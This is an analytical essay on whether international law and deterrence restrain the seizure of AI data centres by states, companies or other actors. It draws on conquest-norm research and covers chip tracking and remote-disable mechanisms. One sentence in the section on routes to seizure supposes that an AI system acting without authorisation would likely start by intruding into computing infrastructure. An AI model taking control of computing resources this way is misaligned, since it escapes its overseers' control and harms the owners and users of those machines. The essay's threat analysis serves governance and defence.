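# Do legal norms deter the seizure of computing infrastructure by AI-enabled actors?

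## What seizing computing capacity means, and how law could deter it

Law forbids or penalises most ways of taking valuable things from their owners. States may not conquer each other's territory, governments usually owe compensation when they take a foreign investor's property, and breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries. The data centres in which companies train and run AI models are a new and very valuable target. International law, deterrence theory and AI governance all bear on whether existing rules would restrain someone determined to seize those machines. There is little direct evidence, because data centres of this kind are only a few years old. Most of what scholars know about how law restrains seizure comes from land, oil fields, factories and ordinary computer networks.

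### What an AI data centre contains, and why control of it matters

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings that run hardware specialised for AI and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. As a rule of thumb, the buildings are less than 10 kilometres apart. Most of the hardware consists of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A standard rack holds four servers with 32 GPUs in total, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. *Data Center Warfare*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, puts the power demand of a rack of AI chips at over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of conventional processors. The site therefore also needs a high-capacity grid connection, backup generators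 and a cooling system that may use a lot of water.

Computing capacity means a working combination of AI chips and the power, cooling, network, software and staff that run them, so a warehouse of unplugged GPUs does not count.

Computing hardware matters largely because the other ingredients of AI are easy to copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and trained models are easily shared, whereas a chip is a physical object, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it. A few firms also dominate key steps in making chips, and supply responds slowly to demand, so someone who loses a large cluster cannot quickly replace it.

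The sites are also few and large. The 13 American data centres in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held about 15% of the computing power delivered worldwide, which totalled roughly 15 million "H100-equivalents" (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip). Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI (2025) estimates that construction typically costs $29 billion per gigawatt of facility power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is quick for projects of this size. An actor that seized a site would avoid the expense and delay of building one, but the chips age quickly and depend on outside suppliers, so the site would start losing value immediately.

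Whoever controls the machines also gains power over everyone who relied on them. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, notes that the Pentagon's joint cloud and command networks use the same commercial power and servers as industry. Thirteen sites with 15% of the world's stock hold a little over 1% each on average, so losing one would not decide a contest between great powers. But the loss could be sudden and severe for a developer whose main training run is at that site, or for a bank whose records are stored there.

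### Four ways of taking it

Seizure means gaining control of computing capacity without the owner's free consent, whether by force, government order or intrusion. The owner is often not the user, so one seizure can injure several parties with different legal claims. For example, Epoch AI's table of record sites lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the data centre Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a rival AI developer, as its user.

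The most familiar form of seizure is military capture, in which armed forces take the ground and the building on it. A Modern War Institute analysis suggests that new data centre hubs in southern Taiwan could give China a reason to land there as well as near Taipei, and that keeping the machines intact would be a military task in its own right. Capture differs from attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) opens with the Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East in March 2026. Iran denied its enemies the use of some machines for a while but gained no computing capacity.

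A host state, the state where a data centre stands, can seize it without invading. It can nationalise a foreign-owned site, or it can revoke a permit, restrict the grid connection and wait for the owner to agree to a transfer. Lawyers call this expropriation when the state takes the property outright or when its measures have the same effect. *AI Data Center Buildout*, a note to investors from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains why the temptation grows with time. Governments compete for a project before construction, but once the company has sunk billions into a campus tied to one grid node and one water system, it cannot leave, and the state gains the bargaining advantage. Some governments also want control for the sake of digital sovereignty. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that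 building them locally does not guarantee digital sovereignty if foreign entities run them.

Governments can also requisition computing capacity from their own companies. Requisition is a government's compulsory use of private property, usually temporary and paid for, without a change of ownership. A government might order a cloud company to remove its customers from a cluster and run military work instead. Military dependence on private companies provides a motive. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes critical military capabilities that depend on commercial service agreements with profit-driven firms. No foreign state loses anything in such a case, so the restraints have to come from the country's own constitution, statutes and courts.

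In a remote intrusion, the intruder takes control of the machines over a network and runs its own work on them, while the owner keeps the building and legal title and pays for the electricity. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that American AI data centres are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. Much of the concern in that paper is about theft of secrets, which differs from seizing computing capacity because someone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) has a valuable file but still needs chips to run it on.

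Actors that might seize computing capacity differ in which of these four routes they could use. A great power could try any of them. A smaller host state has the machines on its own territory but little reach beyond it. A company, or a faction inside a government or company, might use intrusion or abuse an official power it already holds. An AI system acting without authorisation would most plausibly start with intrusion. The term "AI-enabled actor" covers any of these whose power rests substantially on AI.

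### The deterrence condition

Deterrence works through the taker's own calculation. An actor refrains when

P × V < C + R × L

where P is the chance of gaining working control, V the value of that control, C the cost of taking it, R the chance that a penalty follows and L the loss that the penalty causes. The Wikipedia article *Deterrence theory* gives the usual textbook version, which sets the expected cost of the threatened response against the expected benefit of the act. The form above adds C, the soldiers, money and effort that the taker spends whether or not anyone punishes it.

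In an invented example, a site is worth $30 billion to the taker, and an attempt to seize it costs $4 billion and has an even chance of success. The expected gain is $15 billion, so the expected penalty must exceed $11 billion to deter the attempt. If the taker believes there is only a one in four chance that other states will act, the penalty itself must exceed $44 billion, more than the site is worth. If the operator can lock the chips remotely, and this reduces the chance of gaining working control to one in ten, the expected gain falls to $3 billion. That is less than the cost of the attempt, so the taker would expect to lose money even without a penalty.

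The $44 billion penalty is deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty after the act, while the remote lock is deterrence by denial, which makes the act unlikely to yield the gain. CNA, an American defence research organisation, defines denial in military terms as the threat to deny an opponent the ability to achieve its objectives through aggression. Denial has the advantage of not depending on anyone's resolve to punish later.

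The condition assumes that a penalty can follow a failed attempt as well as a successful one. If other states react only once the taker holds the machines, the expected penalty becomes P × R × L, and the $44 billion in the example doubles to $88 billion.

Each legal restraint presses on a different part of the condition.

| Legal restraint | What it threatens or withholds | Main term |
|---|---|---|
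| Ban on taking territory by force | Resistance, outside help for the victim, a collective response | C, R |
| Non-recognition (refusing to treat an unlawful gain as legally valid) | Good title, and with it buyers, lenders and insurers | V |
| Sanctions (economic or financial restrictions) | Trade, finance and assets abroad | R × L |
| Export controls (laws that require permission to sell or transfer listed technology abroad) | Replacement chips, parts and software | P, V |
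| Property protection in investment treaties | An award of compensation against the state | R × L |
| Domestic limits on government | Court orders that halt the taking; payment to the owner | P, C |
| Law of war | Prosecution for unlawful acts; legal room for the other side to strike a captured site that serves military action | R × L, V |
| Rules on intrusion | Prosecution and countermeasures | R × L |

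Much of the table consists of punishment after the fact. According to Quinn Emanuel's note, the usual remedy under an investment treaty is money, not an order to reverse the measure. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) makes a similar point about intrusion, that sanctions and indictments punish the intruder afterwards and do not protect the asset. Law contributes to denial mostly through people the taker needs, such as a chip supplier who is not allowed to ship or an official who refuses to carry out an unlawful order.

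Law affects R through more than penalties, because other states are more likely to act together if they agree that someone has broken a rule. Kurosaki argues that the United States and Britain lack this agreement for quiet intrusions into AI infrastructure, because both have avoided the legal position that every unauthorised entry violates sovereignty. Their allies can still impose sanctions in parallel, each under its own statutes, but without a shared finding of illegality.

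Law can also make seizure easier. A statute that authorises requisition lowers C for the government that invokes it, because company staff who would resist a raid will generally obey a valid order.

The condition is a considerable simplification. Its terms represent the taker's beliefs, which may be wrong. V is the taker's gain over its best alternative, so a company that can rent the same chips at a fair price gains little by stealing them, while a state cut off from the market by export controls gains a lot. Export controls imposed before any seizure therefore raise the value of seizing, which complicates their use as a deterrent.

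### Restraint without deterrence

Most actors who leave data centres alone do so because they lack a motive or the ability to seize them, not because they have weighed the penalties. Many do not want the machines or can buy what they need. A small state without a navy could not capture a site across an ocean even if the United Nations Charter allowed it. Denial is a form of inability that the defender has deliberately produced.

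An internalised norm is harder to separate from deterrence. Political scientists call a norm internalised when people follow it so automatically that they no longer discuss whether to. For example, a cabinet may never consider annexing its neighbour's industrial district, and so never weigh R × L. Fear of penalties may have helped to establish that habit generations earlier. But if every penalty vanished, a deterred actor would go ahead, while one following habit would, for a while, do nothing. Habits of this sort developed around territory. Probably nothing as settled yet protects data centres full of GPUs, especially from a government that regards them as a domestic matter.

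### Why the evidence is hard to read

Deterred seizures leave no record, because nobody announces a seizure they decided against. The penalties on record all follow seizures that went ahead, so deterrence had already failed in those cases.

The best-known illustration is a dispute over military threats that *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) tried to resolve. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett examined 58 crises in which a state threatened to defend another against attack, and counted 34 successes, almost 60%. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same material using the same definition of success, but accepted only 10 cases as genuine and found at most two successes.

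Fearon's explanation is that a challenger that expects a firm response starts a crisis only if it wants the prize very much. The crises with the most credible threats therefore involve the most determined challengers, and there the threats tend to fail. Lebow and Stein had excluded cases in which the threats were not credible, which would by itself raise the failure rate. Fearon separates general deterrence, which prevents a challenge from arising, from immediate deterrence, which tries to stop a challenge already under way. Evidence about immediate deterrence can suggest the opposite of what is true about general deterrence.

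Counting sanctions can mislead in the same way. If 100 governments wanted to take over a foreign-owned data centre, 90 might drop the idea because they expected sanctions, while ten went ahead and kept the site despite them. The record would contain ten episodes of sanctions, all failures, even though the threat had deterred 90 of the 100 governments. Fearon wrote about military threats, but he expects the same effect wherever the people whose choices create a case also influence its outcome, as they do with sanctions.

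This reasoning is easy to abuse because the 90 silent governments are an assumption, and someone who believes that law deters can always assume more of them. Strong deterrence would explain the absence of recorded seizures, but so would nobody having wanted to try yet, and the record fits both equally well.

Researchers have some ways around the problem. One is to replace beliefs, which they cannot see, with things that outsiders can observe before a crisis begins, such as alliances and relative power. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* does this for cases from 1895 to 1985, and also counts compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. Compromise matters for computing capacity because a host state that fears the penalty for nationalisation may settle for a compulsory share of the machines' time. Other methods compare behaviour before and after a rule came into force,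 or search the archives for leaders who discussed a seizure and gave their reasons for dropping it. All these methods are imperfect, because power and technology change along with the rules, and leaders rarely write down every reason. Lebow and Stein's single robust success is still suggestive because the threat was economic. In 1964 the United States warned Turkey that it would suspend economic aid if Turkey invaded Cyprus.

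## The ban on taking territory by force, and how well it has worked

Turkey did invade Cyprus ten years after that warning, in 1974, and the Cypriot government still does not control the north of the island. The main rule against such invasions is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which bars member states from threatening or using force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter's two exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and force that the Security Council authorises. Article 2(4) binds only states, so if a company's guards overran a data centre, they would be breaking other laws.

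The article regulates fighting but leaves open who owns the land afterwards. A state that fought in self-defence might claim the right to keep what it captured, and the dispute over Israel's attempted annexation of Syria's Golan Heights is partly about whether it can. Brunk and Hakimi (2024), in *The Prohibition of Annexations and The Foundations of Modern International Law*, therefore treat the ban on annexation as a separate rule, under which no state may acquire another's territory through force or the threat of it, even if it had a lawful reason to fight. They argue that three parts of international law rest on this ban. It keeps borders settled, so that it is clear which government has authority where, removes an old reason for starting wars, and protects a population's right to decide its own political future.

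### How conquest stopped giving title

In the eighteenth century, a state that won territory in war could expect to keep it legally. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, gives the example of Silesia, which Frederick II of Prussia won from Austria in battle and secured by treaty in 1742. Austria's ruler, Maria Theresa, fought a few years later to get the province back but accepted that the rights to it had passed to Frederick.

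Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, explains that the "right of conquest" gave a state authority over land it had already conquered, lawfully or not, but was never a general permission to conquer. Jurists disagreed about whether the right existed. British and American writers accepted it, those in continental Europe were evenly divided, and South Americans rejected it almost unanimously.

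After the First World War, the Covenant of the League of Nations only required states to wait three months before starting hostilities. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and in 1945 the UN Charter extended the ban to any threat or use of force. A 1970 General Assembly declaration added that states must not recognise territory gained by force as lawfully acquired.

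Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the 1928 pact began the change. Brunk and Hakimi think this gives the anti-war treaties too much credit. In their account, the Charter left questions open, and the ban became firmer during decolonisation because newly independent states pushed for it. The date affects how easily the law's effect can be separated from the effects of nuclear weapons and NATO. If the ban existed by 1928, one could look for its effect in the years before them, but if it took its full form only in the 1960s, it came after both.

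### The evidence that the norm works

The territorial integrity norm is the rule and expectation that states do not take each other's land by force. Arguments that it works usually start with Mark Zacher's 2001 article of the same name. Zacher listed territorial conflicts between states since 1648 and recorded which ended with land changing hands. Goettlich reprints his figures, and the last two columns of the table below are calculated from them.

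| Period | Territorial conflicts | Land changed hands | Share | Transfers per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% | 2.3 |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 1.9 |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% | 5.7 |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 2.2 |

The share drops sharply after 1945, but land still changed hands about as often per decade as in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries (last column). However, there were many more states to take it from, since the United Nations grew from 51 founding members to 189 by 2000. Boaz Atzili allowed for this by dividing conquests of homeland territory by the number of states. O'Mahoney reports that the resulting rate was much lower for 1951–2000 than for the three earlier periods, and Atzili found only one such conquest between 1974 and 2000.

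According to O'Mahoney's summary, Hathaway and Shapiro found that almost all the transfers of land between 1929 and 1949 that other states refused to recognise ended with a return to the pre-war border. Victims of aggression who later gained the upper hand also stopped demanding extra land as compensation. O'Mahoney also cites a count of peace accords made after one side had captured territory. Fewer than 5% of those made before 1919 restored the old borders, compared with over 90% of those made after 1970.

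The strongest argument for the norm combines these findings with research on war in general. O'Mahoney cites a 2019 analysis by Bear Braumoeller that found no steady long-run decline in how often states start conflicts. If states fight about as readily as before but borders rarely move, a general aversion to war cannot be the whole explanation.

The evidence that the ban worked is weakest for the period between the pact and the Charter. In Zacher's data, territory changed hands in 16 of the 18 conflicts between 1918 and 1945, so renouncing war in the pact did not stop states from taking land. Most of the reversals that Hathaway and Shapiro count also depended on the Allies winning the Second World War. The Soviet Union, which was on the winning side, held the Baltic states until 1991.

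### The persistence of small seizures

Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, thinks earlier researchers missed many seizures of territory because they counted wars, which leaves out any seizure the victim didn't answer with force. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he therefore counted attempts at conquest, whether or not they led to war.

Altman's coding separates three ways of gaining land, which *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) compares to the options of an armed robber. Trying to conquer a whole state is like shooting a man and taking his wallet. Getting a victim to hand over land under threat is like demanding the wallet at gunpoint. In a fait accompli, a state takes a small area and leaves the other side to accept the loss or escalate, like a robber who grabs the wallet and bets that the man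 will not fight to get it back. An episode counts only if the taker intends lasting control, so the data exclude raids that carry something off and withdraw.

Altman (2017), in *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, counted 112 of these land grabs between 1918 and 2016. His 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, uses a wider set of 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from Dartmouth's Dickey Center. That is about five attempts every three years. Attempts to conquer whole states became rare after 1945, while small seizures continued and became the main form of conquest.

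States have also shifted towards targeting territory without people or garrisons. O'Mahoney reports from the 2020 article that unpopulated territories made up 28% of conquest attempts before 1980 and 60% afterwards. The share without a defending garrison rose from 31% to 60%.

Zacher found that 27% of conflicts in 1951–2000 redistributed territory between states, compared with 67% to 90% in earlier half-centuries. Altman also rechecked this result using consistent coding criteria and put the post-war figure at 59%, which is still a decline. This measure is cruder than the attacker's success rate, because it also counts conflicts in which the attacker lost territory.

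In 2018, Altman counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918, of which only the seizure of the Falklands had led to a war. No third party had fired a shot to defend the victim of any of them.

Altman concludes that the risk of starting a war restrains states much more than the fear of breaking a rule about territory. He regards the change in conquest as a result of war's decline, which conflicts with Braumoeller's finding. If war has not become rarer, a decline in war cannot explain why large conquests have.

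### Whether takers fear the victim or the audience

O'Mahoney accepts Altman's data but explains it differently. He argues that states stopped accepting war as a way to settle disputes, so winning a war no longer justifies a claim to territory. He expects governments to describe their use of force as something else, as Russia did when it called the invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation", and to prefer acts that look less like war, such as seizing an empty islet rather than a province. He also expects other states to refuse to treat the result as settled. Figures on declarations of war fit this account. By one count, war was declared in about 65% of wars in the nineteenth century, 9% after 1945 and none after 1972.

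On this reading, small seizures are the kind of conquest that continues once there is a rule against war, so they are poor evidence that the rule failed. Zacher treated the Turkish invasion of Cyprus as evidence against the norm. O'Mahoney replies that only Turkey recognises the state that emerged in the north, which cannot trade directly with the European Union. The law therefore reduced the value of the seizure, although it did not prevent it.

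The two explanations are hard to separate because seizing an empty, unguarded place minimises both the victim's resistance and outrage abroad. Goa, which India took from Portugal in 1961, looks like a better test because it was populated and defended. Many governments accepted the annexation as part of decolonisation, but Argentina failed to persuade them with a similar justification for taking the Falklands in 1982. This supports O'Mahoney, although Altman could answer that Portugal was too weak to retake Goa, while Britain retook the Falklands.

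O'Mahoney's theory is also hard to test, because it accounts for states that obey the ban, evade it or make excuses for breaking it. A government openly claiming land by right of victory would count against the theory, but even Russia held referendums in the Ukrainian territory it annexed.

### Nuclear weapons, alliances and trade

Nuclear weapons, the Cold War alliances and the post-war growth of trade all appeared within a few years of the Charter, so a simple comparison of the world before and after 1945 cannot separate their effects from the law's.

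Nuclear weapons explain only part of the fall in conquest, because most neighbouring states do not have them and the fall extends well beyond those that do. They have not prevented small seizures either. Altman notes that by 2018 nuclear powers had fought each other twice, at Zhenbao Island in 1969 (China and the Soviet Union) and at Kargil in 1999 (Pakistan and India). Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, seized the Falklands from Britain, which had them. Nuclear weapons may well have helped to keep such fights small.

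The island record suggests that allies do little to rescue the victims of small seizures. But Fearon's selection problem applies here too, since places under firm allied protection may be missing from the record. Altman gives the example of West Berlin. The Western garrison there could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but killing its soldiers would have brought their governments into a war.

Trade can make conquest less attractive because buying what the land provides can be cheaper than seizing it. Goettlich describes this reasoning among nineteenth-century British free traders, who expected to gain more influence in Latin America through commerce than through direct rule. But free-trade ideas did not end conquest within Europe in the same period, so trade alone is probably not enough to prevent it.

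Goettlich's main finding is that European states never conquered territory from each other's established colonies between 1815 and 1914, although they fought 18 wars among themselves and subjugated non-European peoples with great violence. This is useful evidence because neither nuclear weapons nor the United Nations existed then. He attributes the restraint mainly to law and shared institutions. The great powers opposed one-sided changes by default, treaties fixed the boundaries, and the claim to reunite a nation, which justified many conquests in Europe, did not apply between colonies. Europeans also had an interest in not fighting each other in front of the populations they ruled.

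This shows that a rule can restrain powerful states for a century without a nuclear threat behind it. But the rule protected only a club of states, and though it held throughout peacetime, it gave way once those states were at war for other reasons. When war broke out in Europe in 1914, Goettlich recounts, Belgium at first ordered its forces in Africa not to attack the neighbouring German colonies, but opposition from London helped defeat this attempt at neutrality.

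The most plausible way to combine these explanations is that law helps outsiders decide whose side to take, which makes large, open conquests riskier for the conqueror. When Iraq invaded and annexed Kuwait in 1990, Kuwait had no defence treaty with the United States, yet an American-led coalition expelled Iraq with the Security Council's authorisation. Oil and regional security gave the coalition's members strong reasons to act, and the clear breach of the rule made the coalition easier to assemble. No comparable coalition has formed in response to the seizure of an uninhabited island.

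### Strain since 2022

Russia took Crimea in 2014 by fait accompli, betting that neither Ukraine nor NATO would attack to recover it. The full-scale invasion of 2022 is harder to reconcile with Altman's view that states now avoid aggression likely to start a war. Tanisha Fazal, a scholar of conquest whom Goettlich quotes, warned that year that the norm against conquest could become "another casualty of this war".

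Brunk and Hakimi share the concern because most governments condemned Russia's use of force but rarely singled out the annexations as a violation of a separate and more basic rule. If governments do not object to annexation in particular, the next state to attempt it has less reason to expect objections. Goettlich thinks states are more likely to change how they apply the principle than to abandon it, much as the nineteenth-century version protected only some territories.

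In its campaign for Greenland, the United States put pressure on a norm it had long defended. Responsible Statecraft's *Tech billionaires behind Greenland bid want to build 'freedom cities'* reports that President Trump said he would take the Danish territory "whether they like it or not" and told the New York Times that he did not need international law. He also reportedly told special forces commanders to draw up an invasion plan, although senior military officials warned that an invasion would violate international law and NATO treaties. KQED (2026) reported that in January 2026 he announced a "framework" for a deal with NATO's secretary general and dropped the tariffs he had threatened. But in April he was still saying "We want Greenland", in a recording that opens Texas Public Radio's *An inside look at President Trump's campaign to acquire Greenland* (2026).

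The officials' warning is a rare visible sign that law was considered in a decision about seizure. It does not establish that law was the reason no invasion had followed by then, because the damage to NATO, the cost of an invasion and the prospect of a deal would also have been reasons not to invade. The threats also breach Article 2(4) if other states understood them as threats of force, since the article covers threats as well as attacks.

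### What small seizures suggest about an isolated data centre

Altman's cases are islands, border strips and provinces, so any lesson for data centres is an inference. Like the places that states now tend to seize, a remote data centre with a small technical staff and private guards would have few residents and no garrison. The comparison works best for a site near a coast or border. An army would have to cross much of the host state to reach one deep inland, and invasions of that sort start wars.

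In the earlier invented example, the expected penalty had to exceed $11 billion to deter an attempt on a $30 billion site. If war were the only penalty and followed one seizure in 36, as in the island record, it would have to cost the taker more than $396 billion. A war against a capable opponent could cost that much, so even a small risk of one might deter a cautious government. A government that was sure it could avoid war would not be deterred, but it could be wrong. According to the Dickey Center's notice, Altman's book traces many post-1945 wars to miscalculated faits accomplis.

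One in 36 is probably too low for a data centre, because states chose those islands partly for the weak response they expected. The value of the target also matters. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of disputed land does little to explain seizures since 1945. They suspect that many begin with military officers who want promotion or political office. The record therefore contains little evidence about how a victim reacts to losing something worth tens of billions of dollars. The victim would have more reason to fight than it would over a small island, but the attacker would also have more reason to accept that risk.

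An actor can seize computing infrastructure without claiming the land it stands on. A government could occupy a site, call the occupation temporary protection of critical infrastructure and disclaim any territorial ambition. Article 2(4) would still forbid the use of force, but the ban on annexation, which concerns title to land, might never apply. O'Mahoney's account suggests that a plausible relabelling like this would weaken other countries' reaction.

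Altman often recommends a tripwire against faits accomplis, a small force whose loss would draw its government into the fight. At a data centre abroad, this could be a few soldiers from the owner's home country. Altman cautions that deploying such a force can be provocative, and that for the United States the risks may outweigh the benefit. A host state that built the site for digital sovereignty might also refuse foreign troops.

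## How computing capacity differs from land as a thing to seize

Turkey has held northern Cyprus since 1974, and the land is as usable now as it was then. A cluster of AI chips seized today would be nearly worthless long before fifty years had passed, and it would depend on foreign suppliers from the start. The record of territorial seizures is therefore only a rough guide to what an actor would gain by seizing computing capacity and which penalties would hurt that actor.

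### A prize that loses value

Chips wear out, but their owner probably loses more to obsolescence, because a newer chip does more work with the same electricity. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) uses Nvidia's H100 as its standard chip and notes that it was already approaching the end of its life. Nvidia had introduced it only four years earlier.

How quickly seized chips lose their value depends on what the taker wants them for. If the record for computing power at a single site kept doubling every seven months, a site that matched the record when it was seized would have less than a tenth of the new record two years later. A taker hoping to train the world's best models would therefore soon fall behind. A police force running an existing model over its camera footage would lose much less, since the chips would do the same work each year. A shortage of new chips would also slow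 the loss of value.

### What a captured site still needs

Clancy and Naugle list AI chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers as inputs that a country needs to build up AI and that a rival can try to degrade. Their model is a causal diagram with no estimates of how much each cause matters. A shortage of one input can idle the others, including at a captured site. Soldiers can guard the building, but they probably can't work out why a training run keeps crashing. If the supplier stops sending parts, the captors can strip some servers to repair others, but the cluster shrinks. Outdated software is a less urgent problem, since a cluster could probably run on it for months.

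Farms and oil fields also need workers and equipment. But many countries make tractors and drilling gear, while very few firms can supply AI chips. Cutting off labor and supplies would be much less effective against an actor that already had its own engineers and a stock of spare parts.

The machines are also easy to wreck. According to Clancy and Naugle, Iran deliberately hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates in the March 2026 attacks, but debris from a downed drone was enough to damage the one in Bahrain. Iran later threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but did not follow through. An owner could make a similar threat against its own site after losing it, or departing staff could sabotage the cooling. That would be deterrence by denial, although a taker may doubt that a company would destroy billions of dollars of its own equipment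 while it still hoped to get it back.

### Moving, hiding and disabling chips

Unlike land, seized servers can be loaded onto lorries and taken away, and the owner may never find out where they went. But Clancy and Naugle note that older data centres may lack the electrical supply and liquid cooling the chips need. Moving a whole cluster would require an empty site with as much electrical capacity as the original, or many small ones.

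Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how governments could track chips under a treaty. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because hidden sites may be hard to detect and partly because better distributed training methods let many sites work together. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras immediately, but they would need access to the building, which someone who had seized the chips would refuse.

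The alternative is a location check built into the chip or into a second processor beside it. Servers in known places send the chip a message, and it replies using a secret digital key. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. However, anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location by answering from somewhere else.

A location check would help to trace stolen chips, but it would do little about a seizure in which someone takes control of the chips without moving them. To counter that kind of seizure, the owner needs a way to stop the machines. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that controls which other chips an AI chip may connect to, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In principle, an owner could set the processor to require fresh permission every week, and the chips would stop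 working together once the permission ran out.

A milder design limits how much data can flow in and out of small groups of chips, such as groups of 128. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. An owner who only serves customers might accept that limit, and it would make the site less valuable to anyone who wanted to train a frontier model there.

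In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but they warned that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. A typical site may therefore not have such protection. Operators can revoke accounts and withhold updates remotely, but someone who seizes the hardware and has good engineers could replace much of the software.

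A remote switch also gives its holder power over lawful users. A host state that built a data centre for digital sovereignty therefore has reason to refuse such a switch, and an intruder who stole the keys could hold the whole cluster to ransom.

### Taking the use, keeping the output

Someone who seizes land normally has to be on it to use it, but an actor can gain the use of a computing cluster through intrusion or requisition while the owner keeps the title. The owner then loses hours of computation, which outsiders would find harder to notice or get angry about than the loss of a province.

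Someone who seizes computing capacity can keep what it produces after giving it back. They could spend three months training a model, copy the weights and return the machines in working order. Unlike a harvest kept from a seized field, which is gone once eaten, the model can run on any suitable chips for as long as it is useful.

Owners can also move information out of reach before a seizure. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, recalls that Iraqi forces ransacked the bank computers in Kuwait City in 1990 but found that the money had already been transferred out electronically. An AI developer with a few hours' warning could likewise delete the weights stored at a threatened site and keep a copy elsewhere, so whoever seized the site would get the chips but not the models.

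### How states and suppliers divide control

An army that occupies land usually controls it, but people in other countries often have partial control over a data centre. The host state controls the police, permits and power lines. The operator's home state can give orders to the company that runs the machines. The chip supplier and its government decide who gets replacement chips.

Richardson and colleagues measured how often these are different countries. The 775 projects they studied are in 123 countries outside the United States and represent about $360 billion of existing and planned investment. They used investment value as a rough stand-in for computing capacity.

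| Operator | Share of value, all projects | Share of value, AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host state (outside the US and China) | 11% | 19% |
| Not identified | 36% | 25% |

Chip design is even more concentrated. Every AI project whose GPUs the researchers could identify used at least some American-designed chips.

Richardson and colleagues combine these figures with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is on American soil, and calculate that the United States could claim legal authority over about 76% of the total (54% plus 48% of the remaining 46%). This may be too high, because China publishes little about its data centres, or too low, because the 48% counts every project without an identified operator as non-American. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent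 building boom.

Richardson and colleagues point out that whether a government with a legal claim to computing capacity can compel access or restrict use depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. If a host state sent police into an American-run data centre, the US government could order the company to withdraw its engineers and stop supporting the software, but it could not make the police leave. The host state would then hold the chips but might have nobody who could run them well.

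A government could also use the same legal tie to seize computing capacity abroad without sending soldiers, by ordering its own companies to hand over machine time at the sites they run there. The host state would object, and the company would have to disobey one of the two governments.

### Whether conquest pays

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a conqueror can profit from an industrial economy. The common view was that a nationalist population would strike, sabotage and shirk until the occupation cost more than it brought in. Peter Liberman disputed this in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). According to Brooks's summary, the book examines five occupations: Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, Nazi-occupied Western Europe, and Soviet-dominated Eastern Europe. Liberman concludes that ruthless conquerors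 suppressed resistance and extracted a great deal. Where returns were poor, as in Belgium, he blames a lack of ruthlessness.

His accounts leave out the cost of the invasion and any sanctions that followed. He is estimating V, the value of control in the deterrence condition, and he accepts that conquest usually loses money once the other costs are included.

Brooks thinks the sample favours Liberman's answer. Countries that are easy to conquer are probably also easy to occupy, so we can learn little from France in 1940 about what would have happened in an occupied Britain. The one post-war case, Soviet control of Eastern Europe, is also the weakest. A Soviet premier learned in 1988 that subsidies to the allies there came to $17 billion a year. Liberman replies that those allies spent more than that on their armies, but the armies' loyalty was doubtful.

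Brooks gives a different reason why conquest might not be profitable, which holds even if nobody resists. A car's engine may come from one country and its transmission from another, so an invader that captures the transmission factory has only part of a car. It must buy the other parts, build them or conquer more countries. The multinational that owned the factory will find another supplier and stop investing in the plant, which will soon become outdated. Brooks deduces these effects rather than measuring them, and says that none is decisive on its own.

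The point about outdated plants applies strongly to a data centre, but the one about missing parts applies less well, because a working cluster already contains everything it needs to turn electricity into computation. Whoever seizes it can use it immediately, and the dispersed supply chain matters only when chips fail or become outdated.

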